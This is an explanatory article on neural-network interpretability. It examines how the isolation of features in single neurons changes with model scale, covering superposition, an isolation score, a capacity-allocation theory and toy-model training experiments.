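# How the isolation of features in single neurons changes as neural networks grow

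## Neurons, features and what isolation means

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small numerical units called neurons. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how neurons affect one another, until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have long examined neurons one at a time. They have found that some neurons are active for one recognisable property of the input, while others are active for several properties with no obvious connection.

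As a network grows, the extra neurons might give each property its own neuron, or the network might learn new properties faster than it gains neurons, so that most properties have to share. The answer affects how well people can understand a large model by examining its neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared models of many sizes and concluded that a minority of neurons becomes purer as models grow, while the rest stay mixed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave a more optimistic estimate for one large language model. He put the share of neurons with one main job at close to 90%, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The two findings differ partly because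 the researchers counted different things and had different standards for what qualifies as a single property.

### What a neuron is

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector $h$, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token separately. The MLP first computes

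$$m = \phi(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b$ a vector of learned offsets, and $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. One common choice of $\phi$, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix then turns $m$ into an update to the token's vector. Each coordinate of $m$ is one neuron. Neuron $j$ takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, adds its offset $b_j$, and passes the result through $\phi$, so for every token it yields a single number, its activation.

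$\phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, which sets individual neurons apart from arbitrary combinations of neurons. This is the main reason to expect that a neuron might correspond to anything meaningful.

The number of neurons is the number of layers times the number of neurons per layer. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) lists layer sizes for the models it tested. By those figures, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion) has 80 × 28,672, or about 2.3 million. LLaMA-2-70B therefore has roughly 600 times the parameters but only 62 times the neurons. The neuron count grows more slowly because a wider model has a longer vector $h$, and every neuron then needs more weights to read from it and write to it. The language models of Dravid and colleagues run from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters,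 or about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. A population of neurons that grew in proportion to the neuron count would therefore grow much more slowly than the parameter count, so any growth rate needs a note of which count it refers to.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The usual working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that a layer's activation vector is approximately a weighted sum

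$$m \approx c + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + f_3 v_3 + \dots$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input, and $v_i$ is the feature's direction, with one entry for each neuron. If only one entry of $v_i$ is nonzero, a single neuron represents the feature, but usually the feature is spread over many neurons.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer.

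These definitions are loose because they depend on what counts as one feature. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call "feature" a somewhat fuzzy concept that people can at least sometimes recognise on sight. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron active for cats and dogs is monosemantic if the unit of meaning is "mammal" and polysemantic if it is the species. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars was for years a standard example of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now argues that it detects V-shaped contours, which both share. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's notion of a single meaning is too loose.

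In a language model, a neuron that looks polysemantic because it is active for both "lender" and "riverside" may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences that share a word but not a meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not a word. In all nine of their models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the shared word produced more overlap in neuron activity. Among ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic had a word form in common. The effect on overall counts seems more modest, as a conservative correction for it in GPT-2 reclassified about 10% of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic.

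### Superposition, and mixing without it

The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Features whose directions are at right angles can be read without interfering with each other, but a layer with a thousand neurons has room for only a thousand such directions. If the layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only when feature directions overlap and a single decoding procedure can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

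They use a very small case to show why a network might accept the overlap. Suppose two independent features, each present in a fraction $p$ of inputs, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value of $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative value means that the second is. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens in a fraction $p^2$ of inputs. With $p = 0.05$, the total expected squared error is $2p^2 = 0.005$. If the number represented only the first feature and the network always treated the second as absent, the error would be $p = 0.05$, ten times as large. Sharing causes little error when features are rare, as most features of text presumably are.

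To look for features stored in this way, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a larger set of rarely active features. Bricken and colleagues used them to split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Single neurons are still worth studying, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs.

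Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and we rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives a less artificial case. A network can multiply two inputs $x$ and $y$ by computing $((x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2)/4$. The neurons that do this respond to both inputs, although there are only two things to represent.

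Training can even favour mixing several features in one neuron. Bricken and colleagues consider one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for feature A alone, the network predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. The same team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that neurons still mixed features.

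Chan wanted researchers to stop treating "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms, but still thinks that superposition causes a substantial part of the mixing of features in real models, and had no concrete demonstration of other causes in those models. Chan's view seems fair, but because mixing could have other causes, a count of mixed neurons is weak evidence of how crowded a network is.

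### The isolation score

"Monosemantic" is a yes-or-no label, and a question about gradual change needs a quantity. Dravid and colleagues define one as a signal-to-interference ratio. Let $a_{jr}$ be the variance that feature $r$ contributes to the activation of neuron $j$, that is, how much of the neuron's fluctuation from token to token the feature accounts for. The ratio for that feature in that neuron is

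$$s_{jr} = \frac{a_{jr}}{\sigma^2 + \sum_{k \neq r} a_{jk}}$$

The sum covers all other features, and $\sigma^2$ is a small fixed amount of noise. The isolation score of feature $r$ is the largest value of $s_{jr}$ over all neurons.

Here are two invented neurons, with the variance that each source contributes:

| Source | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Recipes | 0 | 3.0 |
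| Legal citations | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Dates | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In neuron A, French has a ratio of 9 / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 9. In neuron B, its ratio is 2 / 8 = 0.25. The isolation score of French is the higher of the two, 9. Recipes have their highest ratio in neuron B, 3 / 7, or about 0.43. Legal citations and dates also have their highest ratios there, about 0.33 and 0.32.

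A score of 1 is a natural threshold because a feature that scores above it accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance. Only one feature can do that in a given neuron, so each feature that scores above 1 dominates a different neuron.

The score measures how well features line up with neurons, not how crowded the network is. In the 45-degree rotation, if the two features vary equally, each supplies half of each neuron's variance, and both scores are just under 1 even though the network has more than enough neurons. The score also depends on how often a feature occurs. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 10 on Korean text, which makes up one token in a thousand, and by 1 on an unrelated property that half of all tokens have. Korean contributes a variance of about 0.1 and the common property 0.25, so the ratio for Korean is only 0.4, even before counting noise. Yet the neuron's strongest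 activations would all be on Korean text, and anyone who looked only at those would call it monosemantic.

Nobody can compute the score directly for a real language model, because that would require a complete list of its features. The formula also assumes that features vary independently, which real features often don't. Dravid and colleagues use the score in their theory and rely on indirect measures of selectivity in their experiments.

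### Four questions about isolation

Whether neurons get cleaner as models grow can mean at least four things: whether there are changes in the number of neurons that isolate a feature, their share of all neurons, how cleanly each one isolates its feature, or how isolation is distributed across the whole population.

The number of neurons that isolate a feature can grow while their share of the network falls. Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons has 100 that isolate a feature, and a network of 10,000 has 400. The number has quadrupled, but the share has dropped from 10% to 4%. This happens whenever the number grows as $N^\alpha$, where $N$ is the total number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, because the share then changes as $N^{\alpha - 1}$. In this example, $\alpha$ is about 0.6. Dravid and colleagues report exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for what they call Rosetta neurons, those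 with a close match in an independently trained model.

The average cleanness of isolating neurons can fall as a network grows, even if every feature that already had its own neuron becomes better isolated. Suppose a small network has 100 isolating neurons with an average score of 5. In the large network, their counterparts average 8, but another 300 neurons now barely meet the threshold for isolation and average 2. The average over all 400 is 3.5, down from 5.

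An average also doesn't show the shape of the distribution. In one network, the largest feature might account for 40% of the variance in every neuron. In another, it might account for 94% in a tenth of the neurons and 34% in the rest. Both networks average 40%, but only the second has two distinct groups. A rising number of isolating neurons doesn't prove that there are distinct groups either, because a small improvement in all neurons alike would also push more of them over any fixed threshold.

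### Counting by feature or by neuron

The isolation score is calculated for each feature, while monosemanticity is usually discussed as a property of neurons. In the table above, one feature in four is well isolated, but one neuron in two is dominated by a single feature. The difference grows when several neurons are dominated by the same feature. If French text dominated three neurons, it would add three to the count of clean neurons but only one to the count of isolated features.

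As networks grow, the share of neurons that isolate a feature and the share of features that are isolated can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example, the small network has 100 isolating neurons and the large one has 400, and the share of clean neurons falls from 10% to 4%. If there are no duplicates and the small network represents 5,000 features, 2% of them are isolated. If the large network represents 15,000 features, 2.7% are isolated, so a typical feature is more likely to have its own neuron even though the share of clean neurons is smaller. If the large network represents 50,000 features, 0.8% are isolated and both shares fall. Which case holds depends on how fast the number of features grows, which nobody has measured directly. In their capacity-allocation model, a theory of how a network divides limited neurons among features, Dravid and colleagues assume that the number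 of features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons. Under that assumption, features outside the well-isolated set become less isolated on average as the network grows.

A study's method determines whether it measures isolation by feature or by neuron. Some researchers start from a list of known features and look for the best neuron for each, which measures isolation by feature. Their list will tend to favour features common enough for someone to have thought of them. Others sample neurons and examine what each responds to, which measures isolation by neuron. The two methods could find opposite trends in the same models and both be correct.

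## Theory: how limited neurons would be divided among features

When a network represents more features than it has neurons, only some features can have a neuron almost to themselves. Dravid and colleagues treat which ones do as an allocation problem, in which the total amount of isolation is limited and isolating some features is worth more than isolating others. Their solution predicts that as the network grows, the number of cleanly isolated features increases more slowly than the number of neurons, while a long tail of other features stays mixed. This prediction follows partly from the scarcity of neurons and partly from assumptions that earlier theories of superposition don't share.

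### Importance, value and budget

Dravid and colleagues rank features by importance, meaning how much the loss (the error that training minimises) would fall if the network could read that feature cleanly. A common feature, or one that helps a lot in predicting the next word, ranks high. They assume that importance falls as a power of the rank $r$:

$$w_r = C r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. The condition $\beta > 1$ keeps the total importance finite however many features there are.

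In this theory, the value of isolating a feature depends on how well one could infer its strength $z$ from the activation of its best neuron alone. Scale $z$ to have a variance of 1. If the feature has isolation score $s$, the neuron's activation amounts to $z$ plus interference with a variance of $1/s$. If both are normally distributed, the remaining uncertainty about $z$ has a variance of $1/(1+s)$, and the neuron provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+s)$ of information. Up to a constant factor, the value of isolating feature $r$ is then $w_r \log(1+s_r)$. Returns diminish quickly: raising a score from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 100 to 201. Assuming normal distributions simplifies the mathematics, but it is a poor description of the rare features that can share neurons with little interference, since these are zero on most inputs.

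The budget comes from a limit on how much activations can vary. The interference in a neuron always includes some noise $\sigma^2$, so a feature's score can't exceed the variance it contributes to its best neuron, divided by $\sigma^2$. If the average variance per neuron is at most some constant $C_h$, the total over $N$ neurons is at most $C_h N$, and therefore

$$\sum_r s_r \le \kappa N, \qquad \kappa = \frac{C_h}{\sigma^2}$$

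The problem is to maximise the sum of $w_r \log(1+s_r)$ within this limit.

### The best allocation

At the optimum, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would reduce the loss. The value of a little extra isolation is the derivative of $w_r \log(1+s_r)$, which is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, so this quantity equals some constant $\lambda$ for all isolated features. A feature with importance below $\lambda$ gets nothing, because even its first bit of isolation is worth less than what the same amount achieves elsewhere. Call the rank at which importance drops to $\lambda$ the cutoff, $r_0$. Solving for the score gives

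$$s(r) = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s(r) = 0 \quad \text{beyond}$$

The budget determines where the cutoff falls. If we treat rank as continuous, we can add up the scores by integrating $s(r)$ from the first rank to the cutoff. Setting the total equal to the budget gives

$$\frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1 = \kappa N$$

For large networks the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Since $\beta$ is above 1, this is slower than $N$.

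Dravid and colleagues call a feature detectable if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$. The last detectable rank is $r_0 (1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, a fixed fraction of the cutoff, so the number of detectable features also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. A stricter threshold lowers the count by the same factor at every network size and does not change the exponent.

### From isolated features to matching neurons

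This count of features is also a count of neurons only if the threshold is above 1, because only then must each detectable feature dominate a different neuron.

In their experiments, Dravid and colleagues count Rosetta neurons instead, which they find by correlating activations across independently trained networks. In their model, if a feature has scores $s$ and $s'$ in two such networks, its best neurons have a correlation of

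$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}$$

If the scores are equal, this is $s/(1+s)$, which is 0.75 for a score of 3 and 0.99 for a score of 100. Clean neurons should therefore match closely, and a single feature should usually dominate a Rosetta neuron.

The formula only holds if whatever else the two neurons respond to is unrelated. Dravid and colleagues argue that a network can pack its less important features together in many almost equally good ways, so two networks will rarely end up with the same mixture. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that comparing networks would detect polysemantic neurons if features were grouped at random, but in their small trained networks the grouping depended strongly on which features occur together. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where they share a dimension, while features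 that always occurred together tended to be at right angles. These networks had only two hidden dimensions, but the same could happen in language models. Two models trained on similar text might then mix the same features in the same way, and their mixed neurons would count as Rosetta neurons.

### An example with numbers

With $\beta = 2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 3$, a detectable feature supplies at least three quarters of its neuron's variance. The budget equation becomes $(r_0 - 1)^2 = N$, so $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt{N}$, and the last detectable rank is $r_0/2$. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical network that represents four times as many features as it has neurons.

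| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank $r_0$ | 101 | 1,001 |
| Detectable features | about 50 | about 500 |
| Detectable features as a share of neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Score of feature 10 | 101 | 10,019 |
| Score of feature 100 | 0.02 | 99 |
| Score of feature 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score of detectable features | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Mean score of all other features | 0.0013 | 0.00013 |

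With a hundred times the neurons, the network isolates only ten times as many features. Most of the extra neurons go to features that were already cleanly isolated. For example, the score of feature 10 rises a hundredfold. Feature 100 goes from almost no isolation to a very clean neuron, while feature 2,000 is still in the tail.

In general, the mean score of detectable features grows as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. The mean for the remaining features shrinks at least as fast as $N^{1/\beta}$ divided by the number of represented features. Dravid and colleagues also average the tail's isolation over the neurons that no detectable feature dominates. In the example, this average falls from about 0.005 to 0.0005 per neuron. This widening gap between the two groups is the polarization they predict.

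In this example, a small number of extremely clean neurons produces nearly all of the increase in the first mean. The median score among detectable features rises only from about 14 to about 15, because newly detectable features keep entering with low scores.

### Where β comes from

Dravid and colleagues infer $\beta$ from counts of matching neurons in networks of different sizes. They fit a growth exponent to these counts, which equals $1/\beta$ in the model, and don't measure $\beta$ independently. The fitted exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 imply a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. But any exponent between 0 and 1 would have implied a permissible $\beta$, so the fit shows only that the model is compatible with slow growth.

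The same $\beta$ determines how fast the mean score of isolated features should rise. If the number of isolated features grows as $N^{0.6}$, their mean score should grow as $N^{0.4}$. This prediction would test the theory because it leaves no parameter free to adjust. However, the experiments rely on indirect measures of selectivity, which may not rise at the same rate as the score.

Dravid and colleagues also simulated activations for pairs of artificial networks whose features already had the scores that the theory prescribes, and then ran their matching procedure. For values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3, and between 1,024 and 131,072 neurons, the number of matches grew at close to the expected rate. So matching can recover this allocation where it exists. The simulation doesn't show whether training produces the allocation, and the researchers leave a derivation from the dynamics of training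 to future work.

There is little outside evidence on the value of $\beta$. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the frequency of tokens in ordinary text falls with rank with an exponent close to 1. If importance followed token frequency, $\beta$ would also be close to 1, at the edge of the range the model allows. With $\beta = 1$ and the other settings of the example unchanged, the share of neurons with a detectable feature falls from about 3.9% to 2.4%, compared with a tenfold drop for $\beta = 2$. This doesn't refute the larger drop, because importance also depends on how much a feature helps with prediction, and many features aren't tokens. But it shows that the result depends heavily on $\beta$, which nobody has reliably measured. *Toy Models of Superposition* listed estimating the importance curve of real models as an open question, and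 suggested inferring it by training models of different sizes.

### What a ceiling on isolation would change

The most important features take a large share of the budget. If we add up the scores in the example feature by feature, instead of using the integral, the first feature alone gets about 60% of all isolation at both sizes. (The number of detectable features drops to about 39 and 390, which is still tenfold growth.) A score can't exceed the feature's variance divided by $\sigma^2$, so the neuron for that one feature must account for at least 60% of the variance allowed to the whole network. The model permits this because it limits only the average variance of neurons.

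If no score could exceed 100, perhaps because each neuron's own variance has a limit, the budget that the top features could no longer absorb would go to features further down the list. With the same values of $\beta$, $\kappa$ and $\tau$, about 280 features would be detectable at 10,000 neurons and about 28,000 at 1,000,000, which is 2.8% of the neurons in both cases. With any fixed ceiling, once networks are large enough to reach it, the number of isolated features grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so their share stops falling.

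The prediction of a shrinking share therefore requires that neurons can become cleaner without limit as networks grow. Without this assumption, scarce neurons, diminishing returns and a power law of importance aren't enough to produce the prediction. It seems to be the most important assumption in the derivation, and it is easy to overlook because it enters only through the form of the budget.

Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a measure with a built-in ceiling. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

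$$C_i = \frac{(v_i \cdot v_i)^2}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

where $v_i$ is the feature's direction and the sum covers all features, including $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer leaves out has a capacity of 0. All the capacities together add up to at most $D$, the number of dimensions.

As in the newer model, the best allocation equalises the marginal value of capacity, but now each feature's capacity is limited to between zero and one dimension. Some features are so important that extra capacity would still be more valuable there than elsewhere even after they have a full dimension. Others are so unimportant that even a little capacity isn't worthwhile, so they get none. Only the features in between share dimensions. If returns increase instead of diminishing, every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

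Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. The answer depends on how rare the features are, which they measure by the kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to a variance of 1. Rare features have a high kurtosis. For $k$ above 3, returns diminish and the best capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{w_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

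with anything above 1 cut to 1 and anything below 0 raised to 0. Here $w_i$ is the feature's weight in the sum and $\lambda$ again is the common marginal value, up to a constant factor.

We can apply this formula to features whose importance follows a power law, with $w_i$ inversely proportional to the square of the feature's rank. We use $k = 201$, which is roughly right for features present in 1% of inputs. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 550 are then each dedicated to a single feature, the next 4,950 features share the other 450, and the remaining features are not represented. With 10,000 dimensions, all of these counts are ten times as large, so the share of dimensions dedicated to single features stays at 55%. This share would also stay constant as the layer grows for other exponents.

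This is a second theory of features competing for limited room, with the same kind of importance curve, in which the dedicated share doesn't shrink with size. It doesn't predict that 55% of neurons will be clean, because a feature can have a full dimension to itself and still be at an angle to the neurons, as in the 45-degree rotation described earlier.

### Dedicated, shared or ignored

The experiments in *Toy Models of Superposition* produced sharper boundaries than either formula. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden dimension to reproduce two features, and varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was. As these settings changed, the networks switched abruptly between leaving out the second feature, representing only that feature, and representing both in opposite directions along the same dimension.

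In a larger version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per learned feature stayed at 1 or ½ over wide ranges of rarity. A value of ½ means that two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, by contrast, scores fall smoothly to zero with rank. If real networks have steps like the one between ½ and 1, a feature near the boundary would jump from a shared to a dedicated dimension at some network size, instead of gradually becoming more isolated.

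Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each 20% less important than the one before. When every feature was present in at least 30% of inputs, each neuron served a single feature. At around 1% to 3%, neurons for the most important features still served only one each, while other neurons mixed several unimportant features. Dravid and colleagues propose a similar division for large models. At 0.1%, however, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic, even those for the most important features.

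So importance doesn't guarantee a clean neuron if features are rare enough. The newer model can't reproduce this result. If every feature becomes ten times rarer and loses the same proportion of its importance, only the constant $C$ changes, and $C$ drops out of the solution. In the older theories, rarer features also do less harm when they share a neuron. A larger model that learns rarer features might then have a reason to share more neurons besides any shortage of them.

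### How much of the tail is an assumption

As long as there are enough features to reach the cutoff, the formula for the scores doesn't depend on the assumption that represented features always outnumber neurons and increase as fast as they do. Some of Dravid and colleagues' simulations had only half as many features as neurons, and the growth exponents stayed within about 0.05 of the theoretical values. The slow growth of the isolated group therefore doesn't require superposition.

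The tail keeps growing only because new features keep joining it. Suppose the number of features were fixed at 1,000, with the other settings as in the example. At 10,000 neurons, about 900 features would have no isolation. At 1,000,000 neurons, the cutoff would reach the end of the list and about half the features would be detectable. By about 4 million neurons, all 1,000 would be detectable and the tail would be gone. In this model, any particular feature eventually gets a neuron of its own. This fits one of the definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which describes a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network reliably dedicates a neuron.

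Dravid and colleagues offer some reasons to expect a steady supply of features, such as the practice of training larger models on more data, but they don't try to establish which apply. Toy models support their assumption when far more features are available than dimensions. Under that condition, in Elhage and colleagues' experiments with equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned.

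Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, examined what happens when a growing network runs out of new features to represent. They trained the same kind of toy model on a fixed set of 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time, and increased the width. Narrow networks represented some features with vectors of substantial length and left the others near zero. As the width grew, more features gained substantial vectors, until at a critical width every feature was represented. The number of represented features per dimension peaked around that point, and beyond it extra width could only reduce the overlap between features.

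The two groups in this experiment are represented and unrepresented features, so their merging is not direct evidence about clean and mixed neurons. It does show that a split can disappear as a network grows when the set of features is fixed. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once, and only logarithmically with the total number of features. A network might therefore not need to be enormous to represent a very large number of features, if few of them are active together.

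The objective also gives no reason for a network to represent the features in the tail, beyond the cutoff, because it assigns value to a feature only if a single neuron isolates it to some degree. The model counts these features as represented, and therefore as mixed, only by definition. In a real transformer, the matrix after the neurons takes weighted sums over the whole layer, so it can read a feature that is spread across hundreds of neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially many features that such sums can read, provided few are active at once. Features could therefore outnumber neurons at every size, though the proof doesn't show that they do. A weakly isolated feature also isn't necessarily poorly represented. If the next layer can read spread-out features well, training may favor isolating important features less strongly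 than the model assumes.

### Whether real models stay in superposition

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence that real models remain in superposition as they grow. They distinguish a weak form, in which a network represents only the most frequent features, from a strong form, in which it represents all features with overlapping directions. In toy models, they could switch between the two by changing the training rule that shrinks or enlarges weights. Under strong superposition, the average squared overlap between directions fell in inverse proportion to the width $m$, and the loss did too over a wide range of feature frequencies.

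They then looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a prediction. These models have vocabularies of more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap if all tokens are represented. The squared overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as $m^{-0.91}$. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition, though they didn't study why.

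This is decent evidence that interference persists across the sizes that Dravid and colleagues studied, but it doesn't establish that the number of features grows as fast as the number of neurons. The vocabulary is fixed, so within a family that uses the same tokens, a wider model has fewer tokens per dimension and is less crowded by this measure. The output matrix also acts on the vector $h$, whose coordinates aren't neurons, so the result isn't evidence about how well features line up with individual neurons. Shi and colleagues add that the $1/m$ prediction depends on how common the features are and on directions being spread about evenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes the superposition of features inside large language models as a hypothesis.

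The toy models of Liu and colleagues suggest one way representation can improve while the share of clean neurons falls. The most frequent features had directions that overlapped only slightly, and the number of such features grew as about $m^2/2$, much faster than the number of dimensions. In the model of Dravid and colleagues, the number of features with their own neuron grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The two results are compatible because a direction can be nearly free of interference without lining up with any neuron.

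## Controlled training experiments

Researchers can work around the lack of a full list of features by generating training data from features they choose, then checking which neurons respond to each one. In the experiment of this kind closest to the allocation model, the share of clean neurons rose with network size until there was one neuron for every feature, whereas the model predicts that the share falls.

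### A toy network with 512 known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on 512 artificial features. In the main version, each feature was present in one input out of 64, at a random strength between 0 and 1, so an input contained eight features on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers. The network passed these through a single layer of ReLU neurons and had to reconstruct all 512 strengths. This design let the researchers change the number of neurons without changing the task.

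To find out how pure neuron $i$ was, they presented each feature alone at full strength and calculated

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)}$$

where $F_j$ is the input with only feature $j$ and $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron that responds equally to two features has $r = 0.5$. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if $r$ was above 0.999. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

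Unlike the isolation score, $r$ does not depend on how common each feature is. The neuron described earlier, which rises by 10 on Korean text and by 1 on a much more common property, has an isolation score for Korean of at most 0.4, but its $r$ is 10/11, or about 0.91. A neuron with a high $r$ can also still mix features to some extent. With 512 features represented by 64 numbers, a neuron aligned with one feature's direction also receives input from every other feature, typically about an eighth as strong. Negative offsets kept the monosemantic neurons inactive unless their weighted sum was large enough, so no other feature could activate them alone, though several together might.

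In a network with 1,024 neurons, the values of $r$ bunched sharply at 1, so the clean neurons formed a distinct group. Even the cleanest networks had a group of about 65 neurons that responded to most of the 512 features. This group grew with the compressed input, from about 33 neurons for 32 numbers to about 130 for 128. Together, these neurons computed a rough linear estimate of every feature and raised each output slightly, which accounted for the chance that a weak signal was real.

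The neurons here clearly split into two groups, but scarcity and importance had little to do with it, because there were twice as many neurons as features and all features were equally common and equally useful. The mixed neurons performed a function that involved every feature, rather than storing minor features in leftover capacity. Finding two groups in a real model would therefore not be enough to confirm the allocation model.

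### Networks with the same loss and different neurons

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates (the size of the parameter updates) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four features had neurons that just missed the threshold. At low rates, many more neurons were polysemantic. Jermyn and colleagues also got highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried by starting all offsets near −1 so that no neuron was active at first.

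Developers often train larger language models at lower learning rates, and in this toy task a lower rate alone reduced the number of clean neurons. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes. The loss didn't always stay the same, though. When the task was to compute the absolute values of features, the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

Chance can also produce mixed neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, found that a network's random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron, and that training can then strengthen the overlap. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 512 features settles on one of 1,024 neurons at random. Each of the 130,816 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about 128 shared pairs. Ten times as many neurons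 with the same features would give about 13. Ten times as many of both would give about 1,280, and the share of neurons affected would stay the same. Chance collisions alone would therefore reduce the share of clean neurons only if the number of features grew faster than the number of neurons.

### Adding neurons

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the number of neurons from 16 to at least 1,024. The loss fell until there were more neurons than features, and then changed little. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising even in the largest networks, after the loss had levelled off, especially in a version where feature frequencies followed a power law. The researchers suspect that these networks were still learning the rarest features, which gained monosemantic neurons but hardly affected the loss.

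Some features ended up with two clean neurons, and both were useful. A ReLU neuron's response has a single bend, so if one neuron ignores weak signals, which are probably interference, it can't track strong ones accurately. A second neuron adds another bend, which improves the estimate at high strengths.

The share of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. It fell in wider networks partly because the same number of monosemantic neurons is a smaller share of a larger total. If 512 features have one monosemantic neuron each, the share is 50% in a network of 1,024 neurons and 12.5% in a network of 4,096, although every feature is isolated in both. Limited training may also have contributed. The researchers expected that more training would have raised the share in their largest networks. They had also given wider networks smaller batches to fit their hardware, with 8,192 examples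 per step for 1,024 neurons compared with 16,384 for 512.

Monosemanticity also depended on how many features were present in each input. With 1,024 neurons, it was highest when about 16 features were present at a time. It then fell gradually, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left at about 128 features, twice as many as the 64 numbers in the compressed input. So even a network with many neurons can have few monosemantic ones if too many features are present at once for it to tell them apart.

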